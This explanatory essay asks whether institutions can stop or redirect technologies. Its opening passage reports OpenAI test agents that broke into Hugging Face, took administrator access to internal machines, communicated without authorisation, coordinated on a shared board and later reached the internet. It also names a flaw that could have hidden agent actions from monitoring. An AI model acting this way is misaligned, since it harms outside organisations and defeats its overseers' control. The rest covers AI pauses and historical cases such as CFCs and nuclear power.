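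The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July. It had faded on 12 July, when many runs ended at about the same time, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. OpenAI's staff did interrupt a later intrusion into the company's own research systems, where agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of machines.

The outside investigation has limits that affect how far it can be relied on. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out both the missed warnings and the intrusion into OpenAI itself. The investigators spent six days on the premises, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. They acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite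 them influenced some of their judgement calls. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones examined, ideally by independent researchers.

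### One task or a centre of control?

The agents on the board did some of what a centre of control does. They set up automatic monitors to warn of the resets that periodically interrupted their work, they directed effort towards a common goal, and they had a new board running days after the old one disappeared, although no person wanted it back. They pass the resistance test more clearly than any of the earlier cases. But nobody had yet seriously tried to keep the agents apart. OpenAI had erased the old board by accident, without understanding what it was, and then restarted the same kind of test.

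The agents' shared situation explains much of this behaviour. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents running the same model, stuck in the same way and connected to the same server, would tend to find the same workaround. Training had probably strengthened this tendency, since OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident.

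Some of the agents, however, damaged their own chances of passing to get information for the rest, whereas commuters don't usually abandon their journeys so that strangers can get to work. Other agents stopped reasoning about their assigned tasks altogether. By then the group had a goal that differed from every member's assignment. It seems fair to call this a crude centre of control, which grew out of a shared response to one test and lasted a few days.

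The agents' behavior still falls short of self-direction. They pursued a passing score because OpenAI had trained and tested them on scores, so people set the target, even though they would have hated the methods. A driver who scans a parcel's barcode and then keeps the parcel likewise meets a target set by other people in a way they would hate. The agents never found the general cheat they were looking for, so they did not hold anything steady. The group also could not keep its own members running, since most of its activity stopped when their runs did.

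The evidence would be stronger if agents had used their access to stop OpenAI from ending the runs, or had regrouped after OpenAI deliberately broke them up. OpenAI describes neither. But agents with administrator access to a research cluster might have been able to try, so the late detection is more worrying than the damage to Hugging Face.

Human choices strongly affected what happened. OpenAI ran these tests without many of the protections in its public products. It later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress said in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* that researchers essentially triggered the incident by setting about 200 impossible tasks.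 That is partly right, but impossible tasks alone don't explain why the agents broke into another company.

### Stopping one system

Once OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, it could stop them. It ended the runs, locked away the model mainly responsible, and in August paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

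This did not prevent a recurrence in September, when another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days by Radar Digital's count (*OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

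Three weeks later METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

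There was little doubt that the company could stop an agent, but it was less clear that it would notice a problem in time. Under a new rule, staff who receive the most severe kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would be a great improvement on eight days, if staff follow the rule even at three in the morning when a pause would be very expensive. Thirty minutes is still slow compared with the E-mini market's five-second pause, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut a system down automatically. As with circuit breakers, someone will then have to guess in advance which signs should trigger a shutdown.

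OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such a stop can be narrow, as OpenAI continued to release other products. According to a headline carried by Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), it launched GPT-6 Cyber in early November with a cybersecurity risk rating of "critical".

### Slowing an industry

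When one company pauses, its rivals can carry on. Suppose company A would finish a more powerful model in month 10 and company B a similar one in month 12. If A pauses for six weeks, a model that powerful arrives six weeks later. If A pauses for six months, it arrives two months later, from B. As long as B keeps to its schedule, a pause by the leader delays the most advanced AI by the length of the pause or of the lead, whichever is shorter. A pause by a company that isn't in the lead may not delay it at all.

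In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer commit to pausing when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes commercial sense, but it removes the commitment when competition is strongest. By June, The Next Web reports, the company was arguing that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and was calling for a verifiable system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together.

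Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had not formally agreed to any such rules. An employees' letter called "Pacing the Frontier" added pressure from inside the industry, though its signatories could not halt a rival's training run. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would risk little more than embarrassment.

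On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks. He calls it "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

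On that reasoning, the pause uses up much of any lead Anthropic has. It looks smaller beside the pace of the technology, as shown by the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores earlier in the year, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay. The company used the time, moving more than 100 additional staff to safety-related work and fixing over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei says he will extend the pause if security isn't good enough by January, which would be a harder test of the company's resolve.

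Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, expert assessors working inside the companies, and limits on how fast the strongest models advance. Under one proposed limit, described in a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for some safety work. Amodei compares this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. If the rule worked, it would slow the process that worries people most, AI speeding up its own development, while still letting customers use the model.

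OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. The proposal would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the limit would rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The proposal also does not specify government's role or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. Until someone fills these gaps, it is more a statement of intent than a working system for measuring and limiting AI.

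The obstacles to a joint slowdown are mostly other people and their rules. An agreement between competitors to slow down might count as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Competition law is hard to apply to pricing programs that collude without an agreement, but it could easily apply to companies that agree to be careful. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which supplies the industry, disagrees that it needs to slow down. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller rivals. Investors seem untroubled, since the company's newly listed shares rose 16% on the day of Amodei's essay. All of these people have recognisable interests, which a legislature could override. But Chinese developers would be outside its jurisdiction, and Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

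Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine those that refuse. The EU market is large enough to give developers a reason to comply wherever they are based. But the power applies to models that companies offer in the EU. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so there was nothing on the market to withdraw. Leverage over a product is greatest before its release, which in this case is also when the harm occurred.

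By the intervention test, companies have shown that they can stop particular systems, though often late, and delay their own projects by weeks. No government or group of companies has yet shown that it can slow all the leading developers at once. This supports part of the claim that no one controls technology, but serious attempts began only months ago and the most ambitious proposals are not yet law.

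### What experts expect

In 2023 Elon University and the Pew Research Center published a canvass of 540 technology experts about human agency. Of these experts, 56% expected that by 2035 designers would not build systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that affect their lives, and 44% expected that they would. When Elon canvassed about 300 experts for a report in 2025, more of them thought AI would weaken people's sense of agency by 2035 than thought it would strengthen it.

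The respondents were experts whom the organisers knew of and who chose to answer, so the percentages can't be generalised to all experts. The 2023 question was also about how companies would design their products, so a pessimist might have meant that control was impossible, or only that companies would find it unprofitable to offer, which is a problem a regulator could address.

Even a perfect sample would only have recorded a forecast. Experts know a great deal about how a system works, but whether an institution can redirect it also depends on future laws and on how people react to the forecasts. General verdicts call for the same caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) opens with the claim that governance frameworks are struggling to match the pace of AI. That may well be true, but "struggling" is too vague to distinguish a regulator that acts a month late from one that never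 acts.

A survey of people who run AI systems could collect better evidence than their predictions. It could ask when they last had to stop a system, how long it had been misbehaving before anyone noticed, and whether it stayed stopped.

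## The historical record of stopping or redirecting technologies

AI companies have so far paused for weeks at a time. Older technologies have decades of history, long enough to see whether a ban or subsidy lasted and who tried to undo it.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technologies. While a technology is young, changing it is cheap, but its effects are unclear. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology has spread, and changing it is slow and expensive. A town council in 1905 could have kept cars out of its centre with a single vote, but had little reason to foresee the traffic of 1965. Collingridge still thought control was possible. Since forecasts are unreliable, he advised favouring technologies whose faults come to light quickly and cost little to correct.

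The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how change can become so expensive. Many technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more useful or cheaper as more people adopt them. In his simplest model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two designs, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose each buyer values their favourite at 10 units more than the other design, and every earlier sale of a design makes it worth 1 unit more to everyone.

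At first people buy the design they prefer, so A's lead over B goes up and down like a tally of coin tosses. Once either design is 11 sales ahead, which takes 121 sales on average, its popularity outweighs any preference for its rival, and everyone buys it from then on. If A wins, a subsidy of just over 1 unit would initially persuade the next person who prefers B to buy B. After another 1,000 sales of A, the subsidy would have to exceed 1,001 units.

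In some versions of the model, the winning design is worse in the long run than the one it beats. Other economists, notably Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubt that this happens often, because the owner of a better design has a reason to subsidize its early sales.

The historian Thomas Hughes argued that society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, but that the balance shifts as the system grows and gains what he called momentum. One of his examples is the German chemical industry. Around the First World War, BASF became expert in making ammonia under high pressure. To find new uses for its engineers and equipment, the company, by then part of IG Farben, later invested heavily in making petrol from coal by similar methods. When cheap oil made this petrol uncompetitive, IG Farben turned to the state, and in December 1933 the Nazi government guaranteed a price for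 the petrol.

Momentum in this story consists of skilled staff, past investment and a firm that wanted to keep using both. Hughes denied that mature systems become autonomous. Kevin Kelly's *Ratcheting Up Autonomy* (The Technium) treats momentum as a source of autonomy. Its example is the US electricity system, which still uses the voltages and frequencies it adopted by 1900. But the fixed frequency has not stopped anyone from replacing coal plants with solar farms.

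### Phasing out CFCs

According to these theories, old and widely used technologies should be the hardest to stop. CFCs were about 50 years old when governments began to restrict them. Chemists had developed them in 1928 as safe refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foams and to clean electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but producers resisted wider limits, and world output was growing again by the mid-1980s. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring.

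In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to end almost all use by 1996 and developing countries to do the same by 2010. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, and from the early 1990s a fund helped poorer members pay for the change.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed strict controls, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. It was developing substitutes, and a ban would give it customers for them. Users also had little reason to fight a ban, since they needed refrigeration and foam rather than CFCs themselves.

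Countries have now phased out about 99% of the substances the Montreal Protocol controls. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. To estimate what would have happened without the treaty, Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) ran an atmospheric model in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In the model, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Production might have slowed without a treaty, so the comparison probably overstates the treaty's effect, but the gap between the two outcomes is very large. The treaty passes the intervention test because it took effect soon enough to prevent most of the damage.

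Some production resumed. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions of the gas CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam manufacturers there using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Emissions fell after China stepped up inspections, and by 2019 the increase had disappeared.

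Factory owners brought CFC-11 back to save money and stopped when the authorities changed their incentives, which is what matters for the resistance test. Verification worked because air samples don't depend on what governments choose to report, but it took about five years to produce a warning.

The phase-out also led manufacturers to replace CFCs in many products with HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut HFCs too.

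### Banning blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding lasers before armies had deployed them widely, so they avoided the half of Collingridge's dilemma in which a technology is hard to control because it is already entrenched. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes from a few kilometres away, and the US Army was close to buying a rifle-mounted one. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban. That October, states adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser at about the same time. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined it.

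No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since the ban. This is weaker evidence of control than the fall in CFCs, because armies might have lost interest without a ban. They already had many ways of disabling enemy soldiers, and the ban let them keep lasers for finding targets and for dazzling people temporarily. The protocol also has no inspections. Still, two governments had working devices at the time of the ban, and at least one of them cancelled a planned purchase.

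### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Nuclear power was a mature system in Germany, supplying about 30% of its electricity in 2000. That year the governing Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to phase it out. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, but it reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Eight of the 17 reactors never ran again. The last three closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

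In 2010 a newly elected coalition, supported by companies that owned reactors, returned the policy to its old course. Those companies sued when the final decision went against them, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion.

The larger cost fell on the public. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal-fired generation and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels shortened people's lives. This estimate covers the early years, and it may not hold today because renewables have since grown a great deal.

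Germany's nuclear exit counts as control even if one thinks it was a mistake, because German voters and politicians wanted the reactors closed and succeeded in closing them. They also wanted cleaner air and lower emissions, and closing the reactors reduced their control over those goals in the short run.

### How policy made solar panels cheaper

Governments can also redirect a technology by supporting a competing one. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and other countries adopted similar schemes. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimated how much such policies had contributed to the fall in solar module costs from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012.

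Wright's law relates cost to total output but doesn't explain what changed in the factory. Kavlak and colleagues therefore wrote the cost per watt as a formula with three parts: silicon, other materials, and the costs of running a plant, such as labour and electricity. Each part depends on measurable quantities, including silicon thickness, the share of modules that pass inspection and factory size. They then entered values for 1980, 2001 and 2012.

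Dividing the credit is difficult because many things improved at once. Suppose the silicon in a panel costs $100, and manufacturers halve both the amount they use and the price they pay. The cost falls to $25, a saving of $75. But either change alone would have saved $50, and two savings of $50 make $100. The method solves this with logarithms. It first calculates a representative cost for the period,

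L = (100 − 25) / (ln 100 − ln 25) = 54.1

and then credits each halving with 54.1 × ln 2 = $37.50, so that the two shares add up to $75.

The cost of real solar modules fell by $24.99 per watt between 1980 and 2001. By this method, the rise in efficiency from 8% to 13% accounts for $5.96 of that fall. After 2001, larger factories contributed the most to the fall in cost, at 36%. A typical plant made 13 megawatts of modules a year in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012.

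Kavlak and colleagues then sorted these changes by the kind of activity behind them. Over the whole period, research and development accounted for 59% of the fall in cost, economies of scale for 22%, and practice on the factory floor for 7%. They credit policies that enlarged the market with the savings from scale and practice, and with half the savings from research, the share they assume companies paid for. Together these make up 22 + 7 + 29.5 = 58.5%, or about 60%, of the fall in cost. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policies would still account for roughly a third.

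The estimate assumes that companies expanded because of the policies, but some would have grown anyway, since owners of remote equipment and off-grid homes were buying panels before the large subsidies began. If a quarter of the market-driven savings would have happened anyway, the policies' share would fall from about 60% to about 44%. Sorting the savings also involves judgement, and no formula can show what would have happened if a few particular engineers had never met. On the other hand, the 60% leaves out publicly funded research, which is also a policy.

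Governments therefore had substantial control over the cost of solar power and less over who profited from it. German electricity customers paid for much of the early market, but most of the manufacturing moved to China.

### Fossil fuels and Haff's predictions

Cheap solar power has not yet reduced the world's use of fossil fuels. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that global energy supply passed 600 exajoules for the first time in 2025, with coal, oil and gas all at record levels. An exajoule is about 1% of what the United States uses in a year. Over ten years, wind and solar grew fivefold, but coal grew by 6%, oil by 9% and gas by 21%.

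Haff's theory implies that attempts to limit energy use will meet resistance, and that renewables will add to total energy use more than they replace older sources. Historical evidence supports the second prediction. Richard York (2012) compared most of the world's countries over about 50 years and found that each extra unit of energy from non-fossil sources displaced less than a quarter of a unit of fossil energy, and less than a tenth in the case of electricity. *Fossil fuels continue to play dominant role despite renewables growth*, an article in the trade magazine Oil Review Middle East, interprets the 2024 figures the same way.

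In 2025, low-carbon sources met all of the growth in electricity demand. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) describes fossil fuels in power generation as "substituted rather than supplemented". That description is generous, because the change was very small. Evans and Nam call fossil generation flat, with slightly less coal and slightly more gas. Coal-fired generation fell in China and India but rose 13% in the United States.

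Total energy supply is a poor measure of how far one energy source has replaced another. A coal plant might burn three units of energy to produce one unit of electricity and lose the other two as heat. If a solar farm replaces it, the recorded supply falls from three units to one, although customers get as much electricity as before. Fossil fuels made up 86.2% of energy supply in 2025, a record low. Evans and Nam point out that even this figure exaggerates their contribution, because about two thirds of the energy in fossil fuels never does useful work.

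A better test would compare fossil fuel use with what it would have been without renewables. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) estimates that solar, wind, nuclear power, electric cars and heat pumps installed since 2019 avoided more than 35 exajoules of fossil fuel demand in 2025, about 7% of the world's fossil fuel use. So fossil fuel use can rise while clean energy replaces some of it. But if cheap solar power encouraged people to use more electricity, solar replaced less fossil fuel than a simple comparison suggests.

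The small fall in carbon dioxide emissions projected for 2026 is hardly evidence that institutions have changed course, since it covers one year and is probably caused partly by a war. The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels will drop 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Solar, wind and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand, but the projection also includes a 1.9% fall in emissions from oil, probably a short-term response to the Iran conflict. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) notes that small falls in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009 were all temporary.

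Carbon pricing offers a more direct test of the first prediction, because it is meant to make people burn less fossil fuel. Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 schemes. In 17 of the schemes, emissions were 5% to 21% lower than they would have been otherwise, or 4% to 15% lower after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. Such limits therefore work, at least on a modest scale. In Britain, a carbon price, pollution rules and cheaper alternatives together cut coal's share of electricity from about 40% in 2012 to zero after September 2024.

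Limits also meet resistance, as Haff would expect. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after Tony Abbott won an election campaigning against it. France dropped a planned fuel tax rise after the "yellow vest" protests of 2018, and Canada ended its consumer carbon charge in 2025. But Washington State voted to keep its carbon market in 2024. People made each of these decisions, usually with their own bills in mind.

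The world market is a more plausible source of unintended resistance. If one country burns less oil, the price falls a little and other countries buy more. Factories may also move to where energy is cheaper. If these effects cancelled every cut, world energy use would stay the same without anyone defending it. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) pooled 25 studies, mostly based on economic models, and found that increases elsewhere typically offset 5% to 25% of a country's cut in emissions, so a cut of 100 tonnes would still lower world emissions by 75 to 95 tonnes.

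Haff is right that energy use has kept rising and that limits are unpopular. But ordinary economics predicts both, because people like cheap energy and owners want to use the plants they paid for. His theory would gain support only if energy use rose again after most owners and users had stopped wanting it to, which has not happened.

### Nuclear arsenals

Nuclear weapons are harder for institutions to control, since any state that disarms alone has to trust its enemies. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and about 12,200 at the start of 2025. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made most of the reductions under treaties that allowed each side to inspect the other. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

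The reductions in nuclear arsenals may not last. China's arsenal nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them, and it did so as its conflicts with neighbouring countries were ending.

The arms race is partly out of control, but governments order new warheads because they fear other governments. When those fears eased in the late 1980s, the number of warheads fell sharply. Rivals lose control in much the same way as the two states in the levy example, where each would prefer a joint limit but can't impose one.

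### Cases that history forgets

The Technium describes reversals as "exceedingly rare" and discusses only four. In one, Japan adopted guns after Portuguese traders brought them in 1543, then centralised their production and largely went back to swords for about two centuries. Historians dispute how complete this retreat was, since some guns remained in use.

How rarely societies stop technologies depends on what one counts as stopping. Kelly counts only working technologies that a society gave up without adopting something better. This excludes CFCs, which had substitutes, and blinding lasers, which armies had never widely used. It even excludes most projects that governments cancelled early, when Collingridge would expect control to be easiest.

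The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that many of these technologies looked inevitable at the time. Governments have cancelled plans for nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and an early Soviet computer network, and most countries that considered building nuclear weapons eventually gave up the idea. Few people remember weapons that were never built, so a historian who studies only famous technologies will underestimate how often people hold back.

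AI Impacts, a research group, has collected cases of technologies that people declined to pursue despite strong incentives. Its co-founder Katja Grace mentions geoengineering, human cloning and vaccines against group A strep, a bacterium that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. US regulators effectively blocked trials of those vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Restraint can do harm, but this example is evidence that people can hold back a valuable technology.

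These lists have the opposite bias too, because an abandoned project may simply have been a bad one. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles made them largely unnecessary. Electric cars were popular in American cities around 1900. Some writers blame their decline on customers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but limited batteries explain it at least as well. Maas acknowledges that many of his cases need much more analysis.

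Even a perfect list of successes couldn't show how often restraint works. A list of 160 successes would mean a success rate of 50% if there had been 320 serious attempts to restrain a technology, but only 1% if there had been 16,000. A fairer study would start from attempts, such as every technology that a government or treaty conference formally proposed to restrict between 1950 and 2000, and find out what happened to each.

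### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Substitute | Producers | Visible harm | Outside checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Available within years | A few large companies | The Antarctic ozone hole | Air sampling | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Blinding lasers | Other weapons | A few arms makers | Easy to imagine, but rare | None | No known large-scale use |
| German reactors | Coal and imports, later renewables | Four utilities | Fukushima | Hard to hide a running reactor | All closed |
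| Nuclear warheads | Conventional weapons, in part | Nine states | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Inspections at times | Far fewer, none banned by their owners |
| Fossil fuels | Improving, uneven | Thousands of companies and many states | Slow and spread out | Possible for large sources | Record use in 2025 |

Substitutes seem to matter most. In all three successes, people could keep the service they cared about, whether that was refrigeration, a defended border or electric light. Having few producers also helps, because a government can negotiate with four utilities but not with every car owner. Visible harm gives politicians a reason to act at a particular time, as the Antarctic findings and Fukushima did. Verification is useful when cheating is advantageous, but it may not always be necessary when states have little to gain by cheating, as with blinding lasers.

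Five famous cases can't prove that these conditions cause success, and the conditions partly depend on policy. Solar power became a good substitute for coal because governments spent decades making it one. Treaties can set up ways to verify compliance, and compensation can win reluctant cooperation from opponents, as the payments to the German utilities and to poorer members of the Montreal Protocol did.

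A technology's age mattered less than Collingridge and Hughes suggest. CFCs and nuclear power were well established when institutions stopped them. People's dependence on a service made a technology hard to give up only while it was the best way to provide that service.

Nearly all of the opposition in these cases came from people with recognisable interests. DuPont wanted to protect its sales until it had something else to sell, utilities wanted to recover their investments, and motorists objected to more expensive fuel. The technology itself caused delay only because existing equipment lasts. A coal plant can run for 40 years, and old refrigerators leak CFCs long after a ban. A government can shorten that delay by paying to close the plant early or collect the refrigerators, if its voters will accept the cost.
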